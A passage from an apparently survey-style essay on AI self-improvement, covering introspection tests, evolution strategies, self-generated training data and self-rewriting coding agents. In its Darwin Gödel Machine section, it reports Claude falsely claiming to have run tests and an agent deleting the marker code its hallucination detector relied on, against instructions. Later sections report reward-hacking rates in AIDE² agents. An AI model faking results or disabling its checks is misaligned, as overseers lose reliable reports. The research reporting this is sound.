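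In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel question what models detect. In Lindsey's design, the only unusual trials are those with altered activations, so a model can succeed by detecting that something is odd. Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition in which they changed only the prompt, for example by telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

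Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had passed the original test with few false reports, but they also classified many of the gaslight trials as injected thoughts. When Singh and colleagues added a third option, for a manipulated prompt, neither model could reliably distinguish the two kinds of interference. Llama tended to report interference with its activations, while Qwen tended to report no interference.

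Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be introspection, as long as the report depends on an internal change and does not simply turn the injected concept into words. Singh and colleagues are stricter and require the model to represent something about its own representations. They compare a weaker system to a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a set size. The rule would often be right, but it wouldn't monitor anything in their sense.

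This dispute is partly over the word "introspection", but the experiment also matters for self-repair, because a system that can't distinguish a strange prompt from a fault in its network can't determine where to start looking for the problem. Singh and colleagues think training could probably teach models to tell the two apart.

### Changing an internal state through feedback

A system might also learn to control its activations without being able to describe them. In human neurofeedback, a person watches a score based on their brain activity and learns by trial and error to raise it, often without knowing what the score measures. Ji-An and colleagues adapted the method to language models in 2025 and reported that models could control their activations. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that the models could infer the goal from the task, which showed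 them example sentences with labels that tracked morality. They could therefore shift their activations by writing, or planning to write, a kind sentence.

Aoki and colleagues removed this route by telling the model to repeat one fixed sentence 50 times. After each repetition, a classifier read the model's activations and estimated the probability p that the sentence was, for instance, positive in tone. The researchers then gave the model a score and told it to maximise that score, without explaining what it measured. The score was 100p in some sessions, 100 − 100p in others, and random in the rest. If a model can control its activations, p should become higher in the 100p sessions than in the 100 − 100p sessions.

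The researchers ran 120 comparisons across four models, five layers and three subjects: tone, morality and truth. In 45 of them, the expected difference was statistically significant but small. More than half of these 45 concerned tone. In the middle layer, the sentences' measured positivity rose over time under all three kinds of score, including the random one. Aoki and colleagues note that failing this test does not prove that a model lacks the ability, and newer models might do better.

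Models control their internal states more easily when the goal is explicit. For example, when Lindsey told Claude models to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, their activations moved towards the vector for that word.

### Training models to explain their own computations

Researchers can train a model to explain itself instead of relying on abilities it already has. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists privileged access among the field's core hypotheses. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained to explain its own computations explains them more accurately than another model with the same training.

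Li and colleagues first used standard interpretability methods to find correct descriptions of a model's features. If a feature in Llama 3.1 8B responded to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names". They then fine-tuned several models to produce such descriptions. Each model received the feature's vector through its input layer, as if it were a token. The original Llama's weights stayed fixed, so the "self-explainer" was a fine-tuned copy describing the original.

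The table gives two scores for each explainer. The first is a judge's rating, out of 100, of how well the explainer's descriptions of new features matched the reference descriptions. The second measures how well its descriptions of complete activations predicted the pattern of activity across a text, where 100 is perfect.

| Explainer of Llama 3.1 8B | Features | Complete activations |
|---|---|---|
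| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, its chat version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with activations matched first | 74.1 | 33.8 |

Llama explained itself much better than Qwen or a larger Llama model explained it, but its predecessor did just as well and its chat version nearly as well. The larger model's activations have a different format, so it needs a translation step. When Li and colleagues first trained this step to match the two models' activations, the larger model's second score rose from 12.6 to 33.8 (last two rows). Most of the advantage on this task therefore seems to come from shared representations that closely related models also have.

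Llama also needed less data. With 0.8% of the training examples, it reached 71% to 89% of its final scores on the various measures, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its own. This is useful because reference descriptions are expensive to produce.

In a second task, the explainer predicted whether replacing some of Qwen3-8B's activations would change its answer, and if so, to what. For instance, researchers might run "Paris is the capital of" but insert activations from "Rome is the capital of". In a third task, the explainer predicted whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change Qwen's answer.

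Qwen's fine-tuned copy gave exactly the right prediction 64.0% of the time for replaced activations and 83.4% for hints. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data, scored 54.1% and 58.1%. Before this training, Qwen scored 5.0% and 8.9% on its own behaviour. These are large advantages for self-explanation, but Li and colleagues did not test a close relative of Qwen on these two tasks, so shared representations might also explain them.

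### Describing a change to the weights

The experiment closest to the weights asks a model what fine-tuning has changed in it. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made 4,760 altered versions of a model, each with a hidden interest. One version brought up American basketball, but only if the user's message began with a code starting with three particular digits. The researchers then trained a single adapter to make any altered version answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" They minimised the average error over all the versions used in training:

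L = (1/n) Σ error(Mᵢ ⊕ A, q, yᵢ).

Here Mᵢ is an altered version, A is the adapter, ⊕ means adding the adapter's weights to the model's, q is the question and yᵢ is the correct topic. The adapter is the same for every version, so it has to learn a general way of describing a weight change in words.

On 100 versions not used in training, the adapter's answers for the small model Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 on a scale of 1 to 5. The altered models' own answers, given without the adapter, scored 1.21. A separate model that guessed the topic from their answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. Those questions didn't reveal the hidden interest because they didn't contain the code. The adapter could therefore show a developer effects of a training run that a set of test questions would miss.

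Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to recover a headline from a model fine-tuned on 100 invented news stories about the same event, and it scored 4.22. Neither adapter could perform the other's task, with the topic adapter scoring 1.25 on headlines and the headline adapter scoring 1.22 on topics. An adapter trained to report the three-digit trigger code instead of the topic failed all 100 tests on each of five models. The researchers suggest that a network can reveal a behaviour by producing it, but that finding the trigger requires working backwards through whatever part of the network recognises it.

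Changing the weights also changes the network's activations, and Goel and colleagues leave open which of the two the adapter responds to. They did not train a different model to describe the same weight changes, so the results don't show whether a model can describe its own changes better than another model can.

### From a report to an edit

The reports in these experiments contain far less information than a targeted edit to the weights would need. Picking out one altered sentence from nine conveys log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits, and naming one of the 821 concepts that Lederman and Mahowald used conveys 9.7 bits. Specifying a single weight among 8 billion takes 33 bits, and its new value takes more. A useful edit may involve many weights. Even the topic adapter, which describes a lasting change, outputs a phrase such as "basketball" without identifying the weights responsible.

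Identifying a faulty activation exactly would also not be enough to determine which weight to change. In the small grid described earlier, the weights 2 and −1 turned the inputs 1 and 2 into 0. If the correct result was 1, either raising the first weight to 3 or raising the second to −0.5 would fix the error. But for the inputs 3 and 1, which previously gave 5, the first edit gives 8 and the second gives 5.5. To choose between them, a system must know what the same weights do for other inputs, which a report on its current state doesn't include.

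Predicting the effects of replaced activations is closer to what an editor needs to do, because it means predicting the result of an intervention before anyone carries it out. Qwen's score of 64.0% on that task is the best evidence here that a model can learn to anticipate changes inside its own network. But Li and colleagues chose the interventions, each of which replaced activations across about a quarter of the network's layers for one input. Qwen did not have to find which part of the network caused a mistake, and the interventions did not change any weights.

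## Improving weights by trial and score

Choosing a targeted edit requires knowing what the same weights do for many other inputs. Training methods improve weights without that knowledge. Gradient descent, the standard method, uses only the slope of the network's error with respect to each weight. Evolution strategies use even less information. They run several slightly altered copies of a network and record one score for each.

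### Following the slope

Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the network's error:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

Here θ is the list of weights, L is the error on some training examples, η is the learning rate, and ∇L is the list of slopes, one per weight. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates all the slopes together, working from the last layer to the first.

The slopes are specific to each network and change at every step. But nobody has to know them beforehand, because the same short algorithm calculates them for any network and then discards them.

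Backpropagation needs access to the network's internals, including the activations in every layer, while evolution strategies need only a way to change the weights, run the network and score the result.

### Evolution strategies

One step of an evolution strategy begins with N copies of the network. A program adds small random numbers to every weight in each copy, runs the copies on a task and scores them. It then averages the random changes, counting those from high-scoring copies positively and those from low-scoring copies negatively, and moves the original weights by the result:

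θ ← θ + α × (1/N) × Σ R̂ₙεₙ

The weights of copy n are θ + σεₙ, where εₙ is that copy's list of random numbers and σ sets how large the changes are. R̂ₙ is the copy's score minus the average score of all copies, and α sets the step size.

Suppose a network has only two weights, a and b, both starting at 0, and its reward is −(a − 1)² − (b + 1)². The reward starts at −2 and has a maximum of 0 at a = 1 and b = −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, we move each weight up and down by a fixed 0.1 (σ = 0.1) across the four copies, instead of by random amounts.

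| Direction ε | Weights of the copy | Score | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) | −1.81 | +0.20 |
| (−1, 0) | (−0.1, 0) | −2.21 | −0.20 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0.1) | −2.21 | −0.20 |
| (0, −1) | (0, −0.1) | −1.81 | +0.20 |

The average score is −2.01. With α = 1, the step is

¼ × [0.2(1, 0) − 0.2(−1, 0) − 0.2(0, 1) + 0.2(0, −1)] = (0.1, −0.1).

The new weights are (0.1, −0.1), and the reward rises from −2 to −1.62. Calculus gives slopes of 2 for a and −2 for b at the starting point, so the step computed from the four scores goes in exactly the direction of steepest improvement.

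### Tests on whole language models

A language model has billions of weights, which researchers had long assumed was too many for random changes to work. Earlier studies had used 10,000 or more copies for networks with at most a few million weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used 30 copies to train every weight in models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights. They didn't have to store the random changes, because a random-number generator can reproduce each one from a single starting number, or seed. The whole update can be computed from the current weights, the settings, 30 seeds and 30 scores.

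The main task was Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. To make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example, it could answer 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The researchers compared evolution strategies with two forms of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO, which both use backpropagation to make better-scoring answers more likely. GRPO compares each answer's score with the scores of a group of answers to the same question. The table shows percentage accuracy for five of the seven models.

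| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO (groups of 30) | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

All the methods used the same total number of question evaluations. In most cases, evolution strategies needed less than 20% of them to match reinforcement learning's final accuracy.

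Later comparisons were much closer. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared the same method with a different implementation of GRPO, which won seven of eight comparisons, mostly by a few points. On Countdown, this GRPO raised Qwen2.5 1.5B to 56.4%, far above the 14.8% that Qiu and colleagues had reported, so the earlier gap may partly reflect a weak baseline. *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported average scores across five models on school mathematics problems of 72.07% for plain evolution strategies, 73.26% for GRPO and 73.53% for an improved evolution strategy that accounts for each question's difficulty. A method that uses only scores can therefore perform roughly as well as one that calculates slopes throughout the network.

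The method can also use a much more basic score. *EA4LLM* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored copies of models with up to 32 billion weights by how well they predicted the next token in ordinary text. The prediction error fell steadily, and for models with at least 4 billion weights the method needed less than a quarter of the memory of gradient-based training. But each step requires running many copies, and the researchers expect the method may learn less from the same amount of data.

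### Improvement when every copy is worse

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that the original model, called the parent, can keep improving even when there are no better-performing copies for it to move towards. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown for 500 steps, with 30 copies per step. At first, many copies beat the parent. Partway through training, the share that did so fell to about zero, but the parent's score kept rising. The same thing happened with another language model and with a network of 60,000 weights that learned to recognise handwritten digits.

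The two-weight example shows how this is possible. Suppose training has reached (0.96, −0.96), where the reward is −0.0032. Changes of 0.1 are now too large. The four copies score −0.0052, −0.0212, −0.0212 and −0.0052, all worse than the parent. But two copies score higher than the other two, and the formula uses only the differences between scores. The resulting step, (0.004, −0.004), is small enough not to overshoot, and it raises the reward to about −0.0026.

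Smaller changes would produce some better copies, but Dailey and colleagues found that they slowed training. Even tiny changes to a language model's weights make its score fluctuate slightly, and this noise hides the small differences between copies that have barely changed. Larger changes make the differences easier to measure.

Averaging also matters, since taking a small step towards only the best of the 30 copies improved the model less than using the full formula. For a network with d weights and N copies, a typical update moves √(d/N) times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one, or about 15,000 times as far with 7 billion weights and 30 copies. The model can still improve because most of the irrelevant movement has little effect on its score.

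The procedure finds a useful direction but does not separate it from the irrelevant ones. The update changes nearly all the weights, and someone who examined them could not tell from the weights alone which changes helped.

### The importance of earlier training

Random changes work well only on a network that is already capable. Gan and Isola (2026) used an even simpler method in *Neural Thickets*, with no averaging and no sequence of steps. They made up to 5,000 randomly changed copies of a trained model, kept the 50 that scored highest, and combined their answers by vote. On models with up to 8 billion weights, this method mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies, although the PPO and GRPO models answered each question only once. The method didn't help a very small model, and accuracy stayed near zero on networks without earlier training.

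The gains were also less impressive than they looked. On one set of school mathematics problems, 19.0% of the questions were newly marked correct only because the answer now had the required format, while another 12.3% went from a wrong answer to a right one.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, then got similar results without changing any weights. They gave each member of the voting group a fixed, random bias toward some tokens and again kept the best scorers. On a set of harder mathematics problems, this raised Olmo 3 7B's score from 63.3% to 81.3%, while altering the weights raised it to 74.7%. Most of the benefit seems to come from producing varied answers, filtering out unreliable members and voting.

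This suggests that searching near a model's existing weights may mostly bring out abilities it already has, though it doesn't explain the results of evolution strategies, which produce a single updated model. Gan and Isola leave open whether random guessing could teach dramatically new skills, and their gains levelled off as they used larger models and more guesses. The evidence is therefore weaker against Yudkowsky's claim that understanding makes it possible to find designs that small steps would miss.

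### Forgetting

An update chosen by its score on one task can damage abilities that the score doesn't measure. Abdi and colleagues used evolution strategies to train Qwen2.5 1.5B on Countdown, and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description. Its Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its best level. A model trained with GRPO stayed stable on HellaSwag. By the end, evolution strategies had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had.

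Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explain the large movement as a random walk. In directions that don't affect the score, each step is random, so the steps neither cancel out completely nor lead anywhere useful. After T steps, the total distance should be about

α√(dT/N).

For their model, with 4 billion weights, 30 copies, a step size of 0.00075 and 400 steps across four tasks, the formula gives a distance of 173. The measured value was 173.00, compared with 1.84 for GRPO.

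The damage was less uniform. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. But on an instruction-following test, the score rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 with GRPO. Tripling the number of steps per task improved accuracy on each task when the model trained on that task alone, but caused much more forgetting when the model learned the tasks one after another.

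In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute that large weight changes cause forgetting. They found that a small share of the larger changes produced the whole gain on the task, and that with suitable settings models largely kept their other abilities. They attribute the earlier results to overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to a small training set. The studies by Abdi and colleagues and by Hoy and colleagues each used only 200 training examples per task.

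Someone who knew which weights supported general knowledge could avoid changing them, but forgetting can be reduced without that knowledge. GRPO doesn't identify those weights either, and it caused much less forgetting in most of these tests. A developer can also include old tasks in the score or stop training earlier, though these remedies protect only the abilities that someone thinks to test.

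### A model that writes its own training data

In all these experiments, the model does not help decide how its weights change. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) gives it a larger role through a system called SEAL. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, and a standard algorithm trains an adapter on both. The updated model then answers questions without seeing the passage. The model never receives its weights as input, which the researchers call "infeasible".

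The updated model's score serves as the reward for writing the data. In each round, Qwen2.5 7B wrote five lists for each of 50 passages. The researchers tested every list, kept the best one for each passage, and trained the model to write more like those. For comparison, they also tested data written by GPT-4.1, a stronger model from OpenAI. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly when the model learned one passage at a time and when it learned 200 together.

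| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and Qwen's data, before feedback | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's data | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and Qwen's data, after two rounds of feedback | 47.0 | 43.8 |

If Qwen had already known what kind of text it learns best from, its first attempts should have had an advantage over GPT-4.1's. With one passage, they were clearly worse. With 200 passages, they were 1.6 points better, but that is only about 16 of 974 questions and could easily be chance. Qwen took the lead with one passage only after feedback, so it learned whatever gave it that lead by trying out data and receiving scores.

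It is also unclear whether the feedback taught Qwen anything specific to itself. In the researchers' example, its lists became longer and more detailed. Asking the untrained model for "a long list of implications" raised its score from 39.7% to 49.3%, and asking it to rewrite the passage in several ways gave 49.4%. Both results beat SEAL's 47.0%, and people achieved them by changing a few words of the instruction. Feedback raised the rewriting version's score further, to 55.6%, so it taught something beyond the choice of instruction.

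To test whether that extra gain depends on Qwen writing its own training data, researchers could train a different model on Qwen's data, or give GPT-4.1 the same feedback about what helps Qwen. Zweiger and colleagues did neither, but they note that a separate teacher model could write the data and be rewarded when the student improves. That teacher would learn about the student from scores, as Qwen learned about itself.

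Models also do badly at first when they choose their own training settings. In another SEAL experiment, Llama 3.2 1B chose the learning rate and other settings for learning visual puzzles from a few examples. Its choices led to a correct answer 20% of the time before feedback and 72.5% afterwards. With a fixed configuration designed by people, the model solved all of the puzzles, which the researchers had chosen because they could be solved this way.

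In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3 8B design both its training settings and the instructions for writing its training data. In one version, the model could consult a record of good and bad designs. Its first design scored 4.4% on the test passages because the learning rate it chose was high enough to damage the updated copy. After two rounds of feedback, the model reached 45.1%, while the best human-written instructions scored 50.3%. The recovery relied partly on human work, since the record started with human designs and the model's successful designs largely combined the best of them. Without the record, accuracy stayed between 26% and 29%.

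### Trials, computing power and flawed scores

These methods replace understanding with a score, many trials and the computing power to run them. One of the Sudoku runs by Dailey and colleagues used 30 copies, 800 puzzles and 500 steps, or 12 million answers, to improve one model at one kind of puzzle. A round of SEAL takes 750 short training runs, or about six hours on two high-end chips. The search problem that Pfau described remains, so the developer has to run many trials. Better knowledge of the network could reduce the number needed.

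More trials don't help if the score doesn't distinguish better copies from worse ones. When every copy gets the same score, the differences are all zero and the weights don't change. GRPO has the same problem when every answer in a group is wrong, which may be why it barely improved the smallest model on Countdown.

A score can also reward the wrong thing. Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give short answers by rewarding only their length. With little or no penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Evolution strategies did not, and the researchers suggest this is because they favour weights whose neighbours also score well, which is rarely true of weights that rely on an isolated trick. That preference wouldn't help against a flaw that is easy to exploit. When Dufour and colleagues applied their method to classifying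 chemical reactions, it scored 42.7%, compared with 39.4% for altered weights, but only by choosing the most common class more often. On a measure that counts every class equally, it scored 26.7%, compared with 29.7% for altered weights.

Some methods don't need correct answers because the model supplies the score. *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) describes a system that rewards altered copies of the model for agreeing with the majority. If most copies make the same mistake, the system rewards that mistake. Zweiger and colleagues argue that a model's existing ability to judge answers limits any method of this kind. SEAL relies on reference answers instead, so someone has to provide questions and answers for every passage it trains on.

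## Agents that rewrite their own program

An agent can also improve by rewriting its scaffold while its weights stay fixed. Most such systems repeat the same loop. The agent opens the files of its own program, chooses a change and writes it into a copy. Another program runs the copy on a set of tasks, then keeps, archives or discards it. A version that isn't discarded can make the next change.

Agents differ in when they change themselves. Ren and colleagues describe Gödel Agent, which replaces parts of its program while the program is running, and Live-SWE-agent, which builds itself new tools during a programming task. The systems below finish and check each new version before using it.

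### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the original Gödel machine's proofs with tests. The system starts with one simple coding agent that runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has two tools, one that runs commands and one that views or overwrites whole files.

To make a new agent, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code, the log of a task the parent failed, its attempted solution and the results of the official tests, then proposes one general improvement. The parent writes this improvement into its own code. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

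The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of working agents it has already produced. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5. With four offspring, its weight falls to 0.1. An agent that solves only 20% and has no offspring gets 0.047. The system therefore favours strong agents that it has rarely used, but weak ones keep a small chance.

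Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs to fix in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. They also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed. The table gives the percentage of tasks the best agent solved.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
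|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| The highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive, so the newest agent is always the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The Polyglot figures come from a small set of tasks. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Removing the archive hurt performance the most. Without it, one bad change becomes the starting point for all later changes. The archive also lets the system keep building on versions that are temporarily worse. In the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, two versions scored lower than their parents, but their descendants later outscored every earlier agent. This partly answers Yudkowsky's objection that searching in small steps misses changes that help only in combination, although he had in mind much larger, coordinated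 redesigns.

In the third row of results, the starting agent rewrote all the others but never benefited from their improvements. This setup still achieved 19 of the 30 points that self-rewriting agents gained on SWE-bench. Sakana AI, a Japanese company that took part in the project, says in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself. The other 11 points are consistent with that claim. But a better programmer is better at changing any program, so the gain doesn't show that the agents had learned anything special about themselves.

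The improvements were ordinary software engineering. The best agents could view a range of lines in a file and replace a single passage, whereas the first agent had to overwrite the whole file. They also attempted a task several times and asked a model to choose the best solution.

Claude sometimes wrote that it had run tests when it had not, and in one experiment Zhang, Hu and colleagues set the system to eliminate this. The program attached special markers to records of real tool use, and the detector treated any markers in Claude's own text as a sign of a faked tool call. After only two changes, one agent got a perfect score by deleting the code that added the markers, against instructions. Claude could still invent test results, but the detector no longer recognised them. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and this kind of cheating was more common when the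 code was visible.

### An improvement procedure that can change

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't alter the step in which o1 decides what to improve. People wrote the instructions for that step with coding in mind. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the step editable. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites both parts. The first meta agent gets little guidance. It is told to modify any part of the code, and it can look at earlier versions' results and see how many rounds remain. The language model, the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents stay fixed.

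The researchers used two tasks outside ordinary coding. In one, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In the other, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot as it learns to move. During the search the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. The table shows median test scores over five runs. For paper review, a perfect score is 1.

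| System | Paper review | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 on paper review overstates the improvement, because the starting agent scored zero for giving answers in the wrong format. One later version that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, so an agent that used the right format and guessed would score about 0.5. The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant, though the hyperagents did not need to be adapted by hand.

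Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tested whether skill at improving agents transfers to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They took hyperagents from the earlier runs, froze their meta agents and gave each 50 rounds to produce a better task agent. The best new agents scored 0.630 higher than the starting agents. With the original meta agent, the median gain was zero.

They also transferred the two parts separately. An experienced meta agent working on the original task agent produced a gain of 0.620, while the original meta agent working on an experienced task agent produced only 0.100. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from the meta agent, which could improve a task agent it had not evolved with, on a subject it had never seen. This is evidence against premise 2, because the skill that transferred was a general ability to improve programs.

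The experienced meta agents had built tools for that purpose, including a record of every version's scores and a file of notes. According to one note, version 55 had the best accuracy on paper review, 63%, but rejected too many good papers, while version 64 was more balanced. According to a later note, version 66 accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy fell to 52%. The next version used stricter criteria. These notes are self-specific knowledge of behaviour. Because they come from measurements, they avoid the errors models make when they predict their own behaviour.

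The head start may not last. When the researchers let the meta agents keep changing for 200 rounds of mathematics grading, those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. Progress in their experiments levelled off within a few hundred rounds. In a further test, the hyperagents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents. Their average score over the two original tasks was 0.491, between 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the human-designed rule, but these differences were not significant.

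### Selection by hidden scores

An agent that can see the score it must raise may learn to raise only the score. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tried to prevent this in a system called AIDE², which improves an agent for AI research. The agent works on tasks such as training a small model or improving another agent's prompts. While working, it sees a public score. When it has finished, the system tests its solutions on hidden data and calculates a grade

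g = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)/T,

where r₁ to r_T are the hidden scores on the T tasks. A rewritten agent replaces the current one only if its grade is higher than the best so far. Every version has the same budget in dollars for each task, so it can't win by spending more.

In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the researchers' company, Weco AI, had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the company's agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection. One of these, improving the code of a physics-based weather model, was unlike any of the selection tasks.

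The last agent also cheated less than the first. Srikanth and colleagues asked the agents to speed up small pieces of code for graphics chips, and showed them only how fast each piece ran in isolation. The researchers then put the code into complete training programs to see whether the speed-up remained. Over 38 tests, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% (21 tests) for the first agent to 32% (12 tests) for the last, compared with 39% for the company's agent. Nobody had selected the agents for this, and the researchers can't say which rewrite caused it. One possible cause is that the last agent adds an instruction to its own prompts that hidden data will decide the score and that solutions should be robust.

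The final agent also repaired a scoring program that crashed on all of its test cases if any one of them failed. The repair was honest, but it shows that an agent could alter part of its own evaluation, which is how the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent cheated.

Most of the useful changes were to search and memory. The first agent always built on its best solution so far and put its entire history into every prompt. The last agent divided its attempts among five strategies and replaced the full history with a short summary. If at least 15% of its attempts crashed, it also included as many as three recurring error messages in its prompts. On two of the benchmarks, its prompts were about one-fiftieth as long as the first agent's.

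The loop found these changes without establishing which of them helped, and Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which parts of the final agent matter. The agent contains a rule meant to avoid solutions with suspiciously high scores, but when they replayed the rule on past runs, it had never changed which solution was chosen. Scoring only the whole agent can't reveal that a part is useless if that part does no harm.

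AIDE² is also less self-referential than its title suggests. In the main run, the company's agent made all the rewrites using Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents it rewrote ran on Gemini 3 Flash. This is closer to Drexler's picture of one system improving another. Srikanth and colleagues then had one of the improved agents do the rewriting and compared it with the company's agent over three runs each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, and the results varied too much to show which was better.

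### Selection by reading the code

All these systems rely on test scores to decide which changes survive. In November 2026, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, tested whether an agent could decide by reading the code instead. Their system, ELITE, works as follows:

1. The agent studies its own program and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific limitation.
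2. It builds each improvement separately, starting from the same parent.
3. Simple automatic checks remove versions that don't compile or lack required parts.
4. The agent compares the remaining versions and judges which changes work together, overlap, conflict, are unfinished or are needlessly complicated.
5. It writes a compatible selection of the changes into a new version of the parent, which becomes the next parent if it passes stricter checks.

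In one case, the first version could read the complete output of a long command, another reported whether a command had failed, and the agent that combined them did both. No version attempts a benchmark task until all ten rounds are over.

The researchers compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which favours agents whose descendants do well. All three started from the same agent and used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The other two used scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide their search. The table gives the percentage of tasks each system solved in that set and on two benchmarks that none of the systems had used.

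| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Huxley–Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |
| ELITE, but keeping the highest scorer of the seven | 91.7 | 70.0 | 62.0 |
| ELITE without the automatic checks | 59.4 | 51.3 | 45.3 |

ELITE came within about one task of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench Pro, even though the Darwin Gödel Machine had used the same tasks to improve itself. ELITE did better on the other two benchmarks, where the competing methods hardly improved on the starting agent. Each run cost about $8 and took about 5 hours, compared with $45 and 43 hours. Understanding a program can therefore replace a lot of testing, and it may help avoid changes that suit only one set of tasks.

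It did not replace testing completely. Without the automatic checks, the final agent was worse than the one it started from. Scores were also the better guide when the aim was to do well on a known set of tasks. Keeping the highest scorer in each group of seven gave the best result on SWE-bench Pro, although the researchers ran that version only once. ELITE also has no way to detect its own mistakes. In one run the researchers examined afterwards, the agent's score rose from 60.0% to 86.7% over five accepted updates, but fell twice along the way.

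This experiment partly tests premise 1. Understanding gave an advantage on unfamiliar tasks, as Yudkowsky would expect. But the agents understood Python code, which programmers write to be readable. The result doesn't show whether an agent could understand billions of weights, or how much it would gain from doing so.

### Knowledge of the program and of the model

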